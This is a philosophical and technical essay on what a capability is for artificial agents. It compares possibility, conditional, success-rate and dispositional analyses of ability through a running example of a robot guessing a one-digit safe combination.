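# What a capability is: formal definitions for artificial agents, what capabilities depend on, and how they compare

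## Agents, tasks and what "can" means

An agent has a capability when it can perform some task, whether or not it ever does. A sleeping swimmer can swim, and a chess program that isn't running can, in one sense, beat most people at chess. Philosophers, who mostly say "ability", have long argued about this "can" because judgements about free will and obligation depend on it. Logicians have written formal languages for it. Ontologists, who work out what kinds of things there are so that databases can list them, have tried to say what sort of thing a capability is. AI researchers need the notion whenever they ask what a system could do if it were allowed to. These groups define capability differently, and their definitions disagree even about simple cases.

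### Agents, environments and tasks

An agent is a system that receives inputs from its surroundings and acts on them, and it need not have a mind. Goodwin (1993) meant the definitions in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, which tries to give logicians and robot builders a common vocabulary, to cover robots, programs that fetch information from databases, and thermostats. Philosophers usually require more of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. A glass therefore has no ability to break, because it is not an agent, and understanding French is not an ability, because it is not an action, although speaking French is. The entry concedes that the boundaries of both "agent" and "action" are contentious and vague. The looser engineering sense suits artificial agents better because it lets us ask whether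 a thermostat can keep a room warm without first settling whether it really acts.

The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions affect or that affects it, including other agents. Goodwin defines the environment as whatever existed before anyone built the agent, and the agent as whatever its builders added. He asks whether a piece that breaks off a robot is still part of the agent, but sets the question aside as mostly academic. That seems right for a factory robot, but less obviously so for a program that calls other programs, because the boundary determines which abilities count as the agent's. If a calculator is part of the agent, for example, the agent can multiply long numbers, whereas if it is part of the environment, the agent can do so only when a calculator is available.

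In Goodwin's scheme, a task consists of an environment, a set of starting conditions and a way of evaluating what happens. Goodwin represents what happens as a chronicle, a sequence of complete descriptions of the environment and the agent's body, with one description per interval of time. The simplest evaluation is yes or no. In that case, the success condition is the set of chronicles that count as performing the task, and the agent succeeds if the chronicle that occurs is in that set.

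The success condition for the task of opening a safe contains every chronicle that begins with the safe shut and ends with it open. Goodwin calls this a task of achievement, and his own example is putting block A on block B. Without a deadline, the set is infinite, and an agent that stands still forever never does anything wrong but never opens the safe. Goodwin borrows a distinction from software to handle this. A program is partially correct if it never outputs a bad result, and totally correct if it also always outputs a result and stops. He requires agents to be totally correct, which rules out the motionless agent. A deadline of 5 pm would also rule it out, because it would have failed once 5 pm passed with the safe still shut.

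Keeping a room between 20 and 22 degrees Celsius is a maintenance task. The success condition contains the chronicles in which the temperature never leaves that range or, in a more forgiving version, never stays above 22 for more than three minutes at a time. Success also depends on the starting conditions. If the room starts at 15 degrees, every agent fails the strict version in the first frame, no matter how well it can heat the room.

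Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes the two kinds of task. An agent drops a transient goal once it reaches it, but must respect an invariant goal for as long as it runs. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) treats them as a single kind, because any goal state has to last at least long enough for someone to detect it. On this view, opening the safe and heating the room differ only in how long the state must hold. Merging them loses nothing formally, since both tasks can be defined as sets of chronicles. They still differ in practice, because an agent can finish opening a safe, while a thermostat can only have succeeded so far.

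Goodwin judges success only by observable behaviour. "Go outside and see if it is raining" doesn't count as a task, because an onlooker can't tell whether the agent has found out, but "Go outside and open your umbrella if it is raining" does. This avoids a lot of argument about what machines believe, but it also means that the chronicle of a safe opening looks the same whether the agent knew the combination or guessed it. Goodwin also allows each chronicle a number for how good it is and each starting condition a probability, which together give an expected score instead of a pass or fail. Even then, a lucky opening scores as high on that occasion as an informed one.

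### Permission and access tokens

People often say "can" when they mean "may". A police car may stop other vehicles and an ordinary car may not, even if the two have the same engine. Sifakis calls this "authority" and separates it from capabilities, but he also counts holding a licence as a "certified capability", which shows how easily the two are confused. A licence is evidence that someone has checked the holder's ability, but it doesn't add to that ability, and an unlicensed driver could still drive very well.

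In computer security, "capability" has a different meaning. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University describes it as an unforgeable token that refers to an object and gives a program the authority to perform specific actions on it, such as reading or writing. Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term in 1966. These tokens are closer to permission than to ability, but they also limit what a program can do. If the operating system enforces them, a program without the token for a file can't read it, even if the program is otherwise able to read files.

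### General ability, specific ability and opportunity

So that program is able to read the file in one sense but not in another. Philosophers call these two senses general and specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, she has everything she needs, and so has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability. She has lost the opportunity, which means the outside conditions that must hold before she can use her general ability.

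One natural account is that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. The encyclopedia also describes a proposal that defines general ability in terms of specific ability, so that having a general ability means having the specific one across a certain range of circumstances. Most people have no general ability to jump two metres high, but they may well have the specific ability when standing on a trampoline, which the first account seems to rule out. A defender could reply that these people had a general ability all along, the ability to jump two metres *from a trampoline*. That seems fair, but it means that whether someone has a general ability depends heavily on how the task is described.

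General abilities need not be versatile. Suppose a player can serve only in still air, on a good court, with no distractions. Her ability is general because she still has it when she is at home in bed, but she can use it in only a few kinds of circumstances. Simon Kittle calls such abilities local, as opposed to global. Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal make-up and so are shared by exact duplicates, from wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. This is not quite the same as the general/specific distinction. A robot with a flat battery temporarily lacks the narrow ability to lift a box, but it may still have the general ability because it has the narrow one at most other times.

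Regulators make a similar division. The safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI (in the *AI Act Documents*) lists the capability to use tools under model capabilities, and access to tools separately under "affordances".

### Propensity

The code has another list for propensities. An agent's propensity is how likely it is to do something, as opposed to whether it can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to jobs. It finds the best allocation when age and gender play no part, but a worse one when they do, because it is biased. Making the system better at optimisation wouldn't necessarily fix this.

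They also propose a way to tell the two apart. More of a capability never hurts, while an agent can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. Offer an agent 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a 50% chance, or 500 dollars with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). A reckless agent takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the sure thing, so only an agent with a moderate aversion to risk chooses well. The chance of success is a hill, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build by multiplying two S-shaped curves:

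$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is how much of the propensity the agent has, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how steep the sides of the hill-shaped curve are, and $A$ scales its peak to 1. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, the last factor goes to 1. The agent can then no longer have too much of the propensity, and the formula reduces to a standard curve for a capability.

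Their definition of capability includes the condition that more of it never hurts, so no experiment could refute this. They could, however, test whether it is useful to separate capabilities from propensities. They pushed language models from six families towards one propensity or its opposite, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone. Whether something counts as a capability or a propensity is still open to dispute in some cases. For instance, the EU code lists unreliable performance as a propensity, but anyone who thinks that an ability requires reliable success would call it a lack of capability.

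### Competence and performance

In 1965, Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between linguistic competence and performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, and performance as the constrained use of that knowledge in practice. For example, people who know their grammar still lose track of long sentences. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies the distinction to AI systems in general, defining competence as possessing a capability and performance as successfully manifesting it.

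Either can occur without the other. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a student who cheats and passes, and a student who knows the material but fails from nerves. The anxious student has an opportunity in the tennis player's sense, since the paper, pen and questions are in front of her, but an internal obstacle, her nerves, keeps her from passing.

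Saying that a machine has "knowledge" may seem to beg the question, so Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without the word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They illustrate the difference with an experiment by Hu and Frank, who tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One method was to ask the model which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The other was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model can track grammar quite well and still fail to answer a question about it, because answering the question is an extra demand.

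Whether a system counts as competent depends heavily on what "ideal conditions" include. It is presumably fair to let a student use pen and paper for a long calculation but not to give them the answers, and many kinds of help fall between these. Without some limit on the help allowed, almost any system would be competent at almost anything.

### The ten-digit safe

A robot stands before a safe with a dial marked 0 to 9. The safe opens on exactly one digit. The robot can turn the dial to any digit, but it has only one try, and a wrong digit leaves the safe shut for good. The robot doesn't know the right digit and can't perceive anything that would reveal it. Can the robot open the safe?

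Philosophers have for years used a version of this case with a longer combination. In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) borrows an example from Carlson in which a woman named Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. Intuitively, she can't open it. But she can surely dial 448-961-5237, and dialling that opens the safe. Schwarz thinks that "Maisy can open the safe" is true on one reading and false on another, and that she has the skill and the opportunity but lacks the information. A blind guess has one chance in ten billion of opening Maisy's safe, compared with one in ten for the robot's, which has a one-digit combination.

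Suppose the owner has agreed and the robot is certain to try, so permission and propensity are not in question. The safe is within reach and the dial turns, so the robot has an ordinary opportunity to open it. If the robot dials 7 and the door opens, it has performed the task, though few people would call it competent at opening safes. Alfred Mele says that someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in a simple sense, but without the control that an intentional ability requires. A robot that opened the safe by luck would likewise have been able to open it only in this simple sense.

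Whether the robot can open the safe then depends only on how "can" is defined. If it is enough that some course of events within the robot's power ends with the safe open, it can. It also can under Goodwin's informal definition, which requires only that the agent have the effectors (the parts it acts with) that the task needs, because its arm is good enough. If the definition requires that the robot would succeed if it tried, whichever digit is right, it can't. If knowledge counts as part of ability, the robot can't open the safe until somebody tells it the digit, after which it can with the same arm.

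The case raises three questions. The first is what a capability is, if careful people can agree on every fact about the robot and still disagree about whether it has one. The second is what a capability depends on, which might be the arm, the digit, what the robot knows about the digit, or perhaps a bystander who would tell it the digit. The third is how capabilities compare, for example when a second robot knows no more than the first but has two tries.

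## Ability as possibility and ability as success when trying

Philosophers have mostly defined ability in one of two ways. On the first definition, a robot can open a safe if its doing so is compatible with certain facts about it and its surroundings. On the second, it can open the safe if it would succeed were it to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "modal" and "hypothetical" theories. *Agents’ Abilities* (Jaster 2020) traces the split to the different purposes the theories were meant to serve. Logicians and linguists wanted a single account of "can", "must" and "may", and took ability to be a kind of possibility. Philosophers concerned with free will wanted to know whether anyone could have acted otherwise if the past settles everything, so they considered what would have happened had the agent chosen differently. The two groups have mostly ignored each other, although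 their accounts are incompatible.

### Compatible with which facts?

In a 1976 paper on time travel, David Lewis argued that "can" means that an act is compatible with some set of facts, and that which facts count depends on the conversation. He said that he could speak Finnish and an ape couldn't, because the ape's larynx and nervous system rule it out and his didn't. But he also said that he couldn't speak Finnish, since he had never learned it. Lewis thought both claims about himself were true, because speaking Finnish was compatible with his anatomy but not with his anatomy together with what he had and hadn't learned.

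From 1977 onwards, Angelika Kratzer built this idea into a general theory of "can" and related words. The theory uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. A world is accessible if the facts that matter in the conversation hold there too. Then:

$$S \text{ can } \varphi \text{ at } w \iff \exists w'\,(wRw' \text{ and } S \text{ does } \varphi \text{ at } w')$$

Here $\varphi$ is an act, $w$ is usually the actual world, and $wRw'$ means that $w'$ is accessible from $w$.

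The definition applies to anything, agent or not. "Hydrangeas can grow here", one of Kratzer's examples, means that hydrangeas grow in some world with the local soil and climate. The definition also accounts for shifts in the meaning of "can". The tennis player without a racquet can serve if we hold only her training and physique fixed, but can't if we also hold her location fixed. Some critics object that an ability like hers lies in her muscles and training, not in what happens in other worlds. Schwarz, who defends the possibility analysis, agrees that the ability lies in her muscles and training, and treats the worlds as a convenient way to describe what these make possible.

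Suppose the digit that opens the safe is 7. The robot's arm works and the dial turns to 7, so in some accessible world the robot turns it there and the safe opens. On the possibility analysis, the robot can therefore open the safe. Adding the robot's ignorance to the facts we hold fixed, as Lewis did with Finnish, doesn't avoid this verdict. Not knowing Finnish prevents a person from speaking it, but the robot can turn the dial to 7 without knowing that 7 is the right digit. Schwarz notes the same difficulty with Maisy: if we exclude the worlds in which she opens her safe, we also have to deny that she can dial the combination.

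### Kenny's darts and cards

Anthony Kenny published two objections to the possibility analysis in 1976. First, a hopeless darts player may hit the bull by luck once in a lifetime, but Kenny denies that this gives the player the ability to hit it. Second, Kenny claimed that he couldn't spell "seize". He never knew whether it was an exception to the "i before e" rule, so he guessed and was right half the time.

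Logicians write $\Diamond\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is possible", and Kenny's darts player is a counterexample to the law they call T if we read the diamond as "can":

$$\varphi \rightarrow \Diamond\varphi$$

According to principle T, whatever happens is possible. In the possible-worlds theory, T holds as long as every world is accessible from itself. This condition is hard to deny here, because the relevant facts about the actual world hold in the actual world.

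Kenny's other objection concerns a shuffled pack of cards, lying face down. A player can draw a card that is red or black, since any card will do. But she can't draw a red card at will, and she can't draw a black one at will either. This goes against the law that possibility distributes over "or":

$$\Diamond(\varphi \lor \psi) \rightarrow (\Diamond\varphi \lor \Diamond\psi)$$

If she draws a red or black card in some accessible world, the card in that world is either red or black, so there is an accessible world in which she draws red or one in which she draws black. This proof of the law works no matter which worlds are accessible, so the cards are a deeper problem than the darts. A defender could give up T by denying that every world is accessible from itself, but distribution follows just from the idea that "can" means "does in some accessible world".

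The safe has the same structure. The robot can make sure that the safe either opens or stays shut for good by turning the dial to any digit. But it can't open the safe at will, and it can't be certain of jamming it either, because any digit it picks might be 7.

Schwarz replies that Kenny conflates two readings of "can". On the weak reading, which Schwarz calls effective, a novice darts player can hit the bull. If she is recovering from an accident and her doctors want to know which parts of the wall she could reach with a dart, it is true that she can hit the bull, because it is within her range and points three metres up are not. On the strong reading, which he calls transparent, accessible worlds in which she hits it by luck don't count. The agent must do the act as a result of a decision that justifies her in believing she will do it, assuming the act is in her power at all.

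That last assumption is there because of cases like Dotty's. She is in a room with one door, which she wrongly believes is locked. She can leave, although deciding to leave wouldn't convince her that she will. If there are instead three doors, she believes they are all locked, and touching a wrong one locks the right one, then she can leave only by luck. The robot, with ten digits and one try, is in much the same position.

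Neither of Kenny's laws holds on the strong reading. The card player transparently draws a red-or-black card in some accessible worlds, but there are none in which she transparently draws a red one. Schwarz can therefore keep the possible-worlds definition and restrict only what counts as doing the act. Such a restriction has some independent support. We say that someone whose left arm is paralysed can't move it, although she could lift it with her right hand. A less comfortable result is that strong ability doesn't require skill. According to Schwarz, if a time traveller told the novice that her next dart would hit the bull, she could hit it in the strong sense. By the same reasoning, a robot with a trustworthy message that its next turn of the dial will succeed can, in the strong sense, open the safe without learning the digit.

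### An option that secures the result

Mark Brown's logic of ability, published in 1988, gives up the simple diamond. Brown puts two quantifiers into "can" instead of one. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, writes the core of it, which Horty and Belnap later shared, as follows:

$$S \text{ can } \varphi \text{ at } w \iff \exists p \in A(w)\ \forall w' \in p:\ S \text{ does } \varphi \text{ at } w'$$

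$A(w)$ is the set of options the agent has at $w$, and each option $p$ is the set of worlds it leaves open. The agent is able to do something if it has an option on which it does that thing in every world left open. Drawing a card leaves open some worlds in which the card is red and others in which it is black. The card is red or black in all of these worlds, but it is neither red in all of them nor black in all of them, so distribution fails. T also fails, because an agent can hit a target by luck when its option also leaves open worlds in which it misses.

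Under Brown's formula, whether the robot can open the safe depends on which worlds we include in its options. If 7 is the right digit in every world we consider, the safe opens in every world in the option of turning the dial to 7, so the robot can open it. If the right digit varies across the worlds, because the robot can't tell which world is actual, each of the ten options includes worlds in which the safe stays shut, so the robot can't open it. In Kenny's card example, the order of the pack is already fixed, so if the top card happens to be red, taking it secures a red card. Brown's formula avoids the conclusion that the agent can pick a red card only if the options include worlds in which the pack is in a different order. The formula can account for the agent's ignorance, but only if we choose the worlds to reflect it.

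Requiring success in *every* world is also strict. By this standard, a basketball player who sinks 99 free throws out of 100 can't sink one, as long as a miss remains possible. Negation raises another problem. "She cannot but eat another biscuit" means that she can't avoid eating one. On Brown's account, it means only that no option guarantees she won't eat one, or roughly that she might eat one whatever she does. Brown accepted this result, but Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan reject it in *Agentive Modals* (2016) because someone who cannot but eat a biscuit is compelled to eat it.

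### If the agent tried

According to the conditional analysis, an agent can do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. The analysis goes back to David Hume in 1748, and its standard version comes from G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912), though Moore wrote of choosing rather than trying, and others have written of intending or wanting. Moore wanted to show that people can have the ability to act otherwise even if everything they do is determined. For example, even if a person was bound to choose to go out, it may be true that she would have stayed at home if she had chosen to.

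On the usual theory, such a conditional is true if the agent succeeds in the closest world where they try, meaning the one most like the actual world. Mandelkern and his co-authors illustrate the appeal of this analysis with Susie, a small child who announces that she can hit the bull on her next throw. Hitting it is compatible with everything about her, so the possibility analysis implies that she is right. Most people would hesitate to agree, just as they would hesitate over "if she tried, she would hit it". A defender of the possibility analysis can't solve this by excluding worlds in which something unlikely or abnormal happens, because Susie is able to utter a sentence of abstruse philosophy right now, and doing so would be at least as abnormal as hitting the bull.

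On the conditional analysis, whether the robot can open the safe depends largely on how it would guess. If it would choose at random, nothing makes it true that it would open the safe if it tried, so it doesn't clearly have the ability. If its program always tries 7 first, and 7 is correct, it would succeed if it tried. The analysis then implies that it can open the safe, although it knows no more than before. Schwarz raises the same problem for Maisy, supposing that the first combination she would dial happens to be the right one. The conditional analysis therefore doesn't exclude luck when the agent already happens to be disposed to guess correctly.

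J. L. Austin described a case in which someone seems to have an ability even though he tries and fails. A golfer misses a short putt and kicks himself, because he could have holed it. Since he did try, the closest world in which he tries is the actual one, where he missed. If the conditional analysis is right, he couldn't have holed it. Austin meant that the golfer could have holed that very putt in those very conditions, and golfers do say such things. A defender of the analysis can reply that the golfer kept the general ability to hole short putts and lacked only the specific one, but that denies Austin's claim about this putt.

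Defining ability as success when trying also has trouble with agents who can't try, because supposing that they try removes what stops them. Keith Lehrer described a man with such a phobia of red sweets that nothing could induce him to take one from a bowl. It seems that he can't take one. Yet in the closest world in which he tries, he presumably has no phobia, so he succeeds. Roderick Chisholm had earlier raised a similar difficulty. The starkest case is a man in a coma. If he tried to go for a walk, he would be awake, and would walk.

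Sometimes an agent can do something only by *not* trying to. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and disrupt it. Or suppose a lift is miswired so that the ground-floor button leads to the basement and the basement button leads to the ground floor. John, who doesn't know this, is about to press one of them. If he tried to reach the basement, he would end up on the ground floor, so the conditional analysis implies that he is unable to reach the basement, although a single press would take him there. And if he tried to avoid either floor, he would arrive there, so the analysis also implies, absurdly, that he can avoid neither.

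The notion of trying is hard to apply to machines. A lift is able to carry 3,000 pounds without trying to do anything. Mandelkern and his co-authors suggest that the user does the trying. On this view, the lift has the ability because it would carry 3,000 pounds if a typical user loaded it with that weight and pressed "up". This works for tools, but it doesn't explain what trying is for a machine that acts without a user, and philosophers who apply the conditional analysis to trained models have to find a substitute for trying.

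### Some act the agent could try

The 2016 paper keeps the conditional but lets the agent try something other than the act in question. Its authors call the result the act conditional analysis:

$$S \text{ can } \varphi \iff \exists A \in \mathcal{A}_S:\ \text{if } S \text{ tried to do } A,\ S \text{ would do } \varphi$$

The set $\mathcal{A}_S$ contains the acts that are "practically available" to the agent. John can reach the basement because he would end up there if he tried to go to the ground floor. The man can breathe normally because he would do so if he got on with some work. In Mandelkern and colleagues' version of the golfer example, a freak gust blew the ball off course, and the golfer could have made the shot because he would have made it by aiming to the right of a certain tree. The man with the phobia can't take a sweet because taking one isn't available to him. The problem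 with "cannot but" also goes away, because the phrase now means that the agent will do the thing whichever available act it tries.

Much of this depends on what counts as available. As a rule of thumb, Mandelkern and colleagues include the acts that the agent could reasonably settle on with the aim of doing $\varphi$, or of avoiding it. The agent must also know that the act is a way to achieve that aim. In their test case, taken from Timothy Williamson, Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and she may press only one. She can press the winning button, the seventh, but she doesn't know that pressing it is a way to win, so that act isn't available relative to her aim of winning. The only available act is the unspecific one of winning the prize, and it isn't determinately true that she would win if she tried. The crew of a falling aeroplane would likewise be right to blame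 her for having said "I can!" if one of the buttons turned on the autopilot and she didn't know which.

A bystander who knows the answer might still say that Lizzie can win, because she only has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues also accept this objective reading of "can", on which the available acts depend on the facts and not on her beliefs. Even the objective reading requires skill. An expert who doesn't know that his darts are heavier than usual can hit the bull in this sense, because he would hit it if he allowed for the weight, but no such adjustment would make Susie hit it.

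So on the objective reading the robot can open the safe, and on the subjective reading it is at best indeterminate whether the robot can. A short argument threatens this distinction. The robot can turn the dial to 7, and turning it to 7 is opening the safe, so the robot can open the safe. Mandelkern and colleagues accept that the argument is valid, and reply that mentioning 7 changes which acts count as available. But this reply implies that, on the subjective reading, "the robot can turn the dial to 7" is true whenever someone says it, because saying it makes that act available.

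Mandelkern, one of the three, later found a further problem. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2024) discusses a reviewer's case, similar in structure to the safe, in which one of ten buttons turns on an autopilot. What is the chance that Jim can turn it on? One natural answer is one in ten, his chance of succeeding if he tries. Another is that he certainly can, because one of the buttons would do it. The act conditional analysis gives both answers, depending on whether we treat pressing a button as one act or as ten. But it gives other answers if we group the buttons differently. If we sort them into five pairs, the answer is one half, because Jim would have an even chance of picking the right button if he tried to press one of the pair that contains it. Sorting them into odd and even gives one fifth. Nobody understands the question in these ways. Mandelkern suspects that people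 divide acts either as finely or as coarsely as possible, and admits that this is vague.

Kearl and Wallace object more generally that analyses of this sort rely on the ability to perform basic actions without explaining it. We explain the robot's ability to open the safe by pointing to something else it could do, such as turning a dial. They don't object to this as an account of what ability sentences mean, but they don't think it can explain what ability is. Mandelkern and colleagues do say that they aim to elucidate ability rather than reduce it. The gap is probably less serious for a robot than for a person, because an engineer can list the commands that the robot's motors respond to and begin the analysis with those.

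### A sufficient share of the attempts

Jaster's "success view" takes something from each of the older analyses. From the conditional one it takes the link between wanting to do a thing and doing it, and from the possibility analysis the idea that context determines which cases are relevant. Instead of one closest world, or at least one accessible world, Jaster looks at all the relevant situations in which the agent intends the act, and at the share of them in which the agent performs it:

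$$v = \frac{\text{relevant situations in which } S \text{ intends to } \varphi \text{ and does } \varphi}{\text{relevant situations in which } S \text{ intends to } \varphi}$$

An agent has the ability if $v$, its modal success rate, is high enough. This differs from its track record, which is the share of its actual attempts that succeed. The track record is evidence about $v$, but an agent that has never tried still has a $v$. The idea draws heavily on Manley and Wasserman's work, which also relies on a suitable share of cases in its account of dispositions such as fragility.

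For the robot, hold the right digit fixed at 7 and let its guess vary evenly over the ten digits. It succeeds in one situation in ten, so $v = 1/10$. An even spread of guesses isn't essential. Let $g_k$ be the share of situations in which it guesses $k$, and let the right digit vary evenly and independently of the guess. Then:

$$v = \sum_{k=0}^{9} g_k \cdot \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{10}$$

The result is one in ten whatever habits the robot has, because the $g_k$ add up to 1. But if we hold the digit fixed at 7 and the robot always guesses 7, $v$ is 1. So the lucky habit that made the conditional analysis give the wrong answer is still a problem here, unless the relevant situations include safes that open on other digits. Including them seems right when we ask about safes in general, but less obviously right when we ask about this safe.

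Jaster leaves it to context whether one in ten is enough. Someone locked out of their own safe would say that the robot can't open it, but a bank deciding whether to leave the robot alone with the safe overnight might well say that it can. In basketball, Stephen Curry can make a difficult three-point shot even if he would miss more often than not. The share also gives us degrees of ability, which the older analyses lack, since an agent with a higher share is better at the act.

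A missed putt is no longer a problem for general ability, because a golfer who misses once may still succeed in nearly all the relevant situations. With the sweets, there may be no relevant situations in which the man intends to take one, which would leave the share undefined. Jaster therefore requires that there be some. To cover acts like breathing normally, the account must also allow intentions other than the intention to do $\varphi$, as long as doing $\varphi$ counts as a success in response to them. This change needs care. A robot that intended to turn the dial to 7 would open the safe every time, so if opening the safe counted as a success for *that* intention, the robot's share would be 1.

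Schwarz doubts that general ability requires success in a wide range of circumstances. In his prime, Usain Bolt had the ability to run 100 metres in under ten seconds, even though he could do it only in a few rather special conditions, and not when he had just woken up, had just eaten or was on an aeroplane. Jaster can answer that only situations on a track, with Bolt fit and warmed up, are relevant. That is a fair answer, but it shows how heavily Jaster's account depends on which situations count as relevant.

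Mandelkern and colleagues also use shares for general ability, but slightly differently. They say an agent can generally do something if, in enough normal situations, it has an available act by which it would do that thing. The order, situations first and then acts, matters because it gives them another explanation of Lewis's remark (they use Greek instead of Finnish). A fluent speaker has, in most normal situations, something to try that would amount to speaking the language. Lewis had something he could try straight away, such as taking lessons, after which he would normally have been able to speak it.

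### Does doing it once show that the agent could?

The dispute is about whether someone who hits the bull on a particular throw had the specific ability to hit it on that throw. Everyone agrees that a single hit doesn't show a general ability to hit it. Kenny's remark about "seize" implies that success doesn't show even the specific ability. The possibility analysis implies that it does. So does the conditional analysis, as long as "if the agent tries, the agent succeeds" is true whenever the agent both tries and succeeds.

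Boylan gives two reasons to side with the older analyses. First, if a terrible player hits the bull by a fluke, it is hard to deny afterwards that he was able to hit it. Second, "I can't hit the bull on this throw, but I will" sounds like a contradiction. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because "was able to" often means little more than "managed to". In *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, Boylan and Schultheis observe that on one prominent reading, "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" implies that he lifted it and presupposes that he tried. If we use "was able to" in this sense when we grant that the player was able to hit the bull, we are only repeating that he hit it.

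Against this, Boylan imagines a darts player who never misses the board but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and the top half when aiming for the bottom. If the board is divided into a million tiny regions, he is sure to hit at least one of them. If success shows ability, it follows before he throws that there is some region he can hit on this throw. That would be an incredible claim for him to make.

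Boylan's solution is that ability claims, like claims about the future, can be indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false, for a time. Aristotle asked whether "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true today if nothing has yet settled the matter. For Boylan, "he can hit region 1" is true if some available act would settle that he hits it, false if every available act would settle that he doesn't, and indeterminate otherwise. Before the throw, the claim is indeterminate for every region. Once the dart has landed, where it went is settled, and we can truly say that he was able to hit that spot. "I can't, but I will" is still a contradiction, because "I can't" is true only if every available act would settle that the speaker fails.

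Boylan's account is about unsettled facts, so it works better for darts than for safes. Where a dart will land may be open until it leaves the hand, but the safe's digit was fixed before the robot arrived, and the robot doesn't know it. If turning the dial to 7, the correct digit, is one of the robot's available acts, that act already settles that the safe opens, so the robot determinately can open it. Its ability is indeterminate only if we count "having a guess" as a single act and suppose that the outcome of the guess is still open.

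Schwarz answers that success shows weak ability but not strong ability. He then has to explain why "Maisy wasn't able to open the safe, but she did open it" sounds so bad, since it should be fine on the strong reading. He suspects the cause is the same quirk that makes "was able to" imply success.

Mandelkern has since defended the success view. Suppose Susie hits the bull once in every thousand throws. Asked for the chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock, we would naturally say one in a thousand. If ability required control, the answer would have to be zero, because we are certain that she has no control over where the dart goes. Nor are people simply reporting the chance that she *will* hit it. In another of his examples, a basketball player makes 10% of her free throws and has a 20% chance of coming off the bench to take one. The chance that she scores is 2%, but the chance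 that she is able to score is still 10%. In Kenny's card example, Mandelkern's view implies that the claim "the player can draw a red card" has a 50% chance of being true, so people don't assert it because it is too uncertain, not because it is false.

These are Mandelkern's own judgements, backed by informal polling. A defender of control might say that people are only estimating how often Susie would succeed if she tried. Mandelkern replies that "there's no chance she'll be able to hit it, but she might hit it" should then also have a natural reading on which it is true, and he can't find one. This is a good reply to Kenny, who relied on ordinary usage himself. It has less force against an engineer who wants a word for what a machine can reliably do and can define "capability" to exclude flukes.

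Suppose the robot guesses 7 and the safe opens. Mandelkern would say that the robot was able to open the safe on that occasion, and that before the guess there was a one in ten chance that it was able to. Its modal success rate across safes with different digits is still one in ten, but its track record is now one success in one attempt.

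## Capability as a disposition that serves an interest

A disposition is a property that shows itself in a certain process under certain conditions. A sugar cube is soluble even while it is dry, and a glass is fragile even while it is whole. Abilities also last while nobody uses them, and some philosophers have concluded that an ability is a kind of disposition. Ontologists have built a definition of capability on the same idea, and it covers screwdrivers and pancreases as well as agents.

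### Masks and finks

The simplest account of dispositions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is much like the conditional analysis of ability. On this account, an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C held. A glass that would break if struck is therefore fragile.

If the glass were packed in foam, it would no longer break when struck. It would still seem fragile, though, which is presumably why someone would pack it. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the disposition, because the glass is still fragile but the packing stops the blow from breaking it. Lewis imagined an opposite case, in which a Hater of Styrofoam tears a styrofoam dish apart when he hears the sound it makes on being struck, so the dish would break if struck even though it isn't fragile.

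C. B. Martin described a case in which testing for a disposition removes it. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In Martin's case, a live wire is attached to a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and immediately makes it dead. The wire is live as long as no conductor touches it, but anyone who tests it with a conductor will find it dead. The device could also work in reverse, making a dead wire live whenever a conductor touched it. Philosophers call such cases finkish.

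In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis proposed a repair that relies on an intrinsic property of the object, meaning one that doesn't depend on its surroundings. The object has the disposition if the stimulus and this property would together cause the response, were the stimulus to occur *and the object to keep the property for long enough*. Martin's live wire has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them, so it counts as live. The repair doesn't help with the packed glass, which keeps its molecular structure throughout and still doesn't break. Lewis suggested saying more specifically that the glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen use the same approach to defend the simple account against all these cases. The drawback is that a glass then loses its disposition to break when struck each time someone packs it, although nothing in the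 glass has changed.

### Abilities as dispositions to do what one tries to do

Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara hold that abilities are dispositions. As Vetter and Jaster (2017) put it in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if it is disposed to do it when it tries. Vihvelin and Fara wanted to show that people can have the ability to act otherwise even if the past settles everything they do, just as a sugar cube is soluble even if the past guarantees that it will never touch water.

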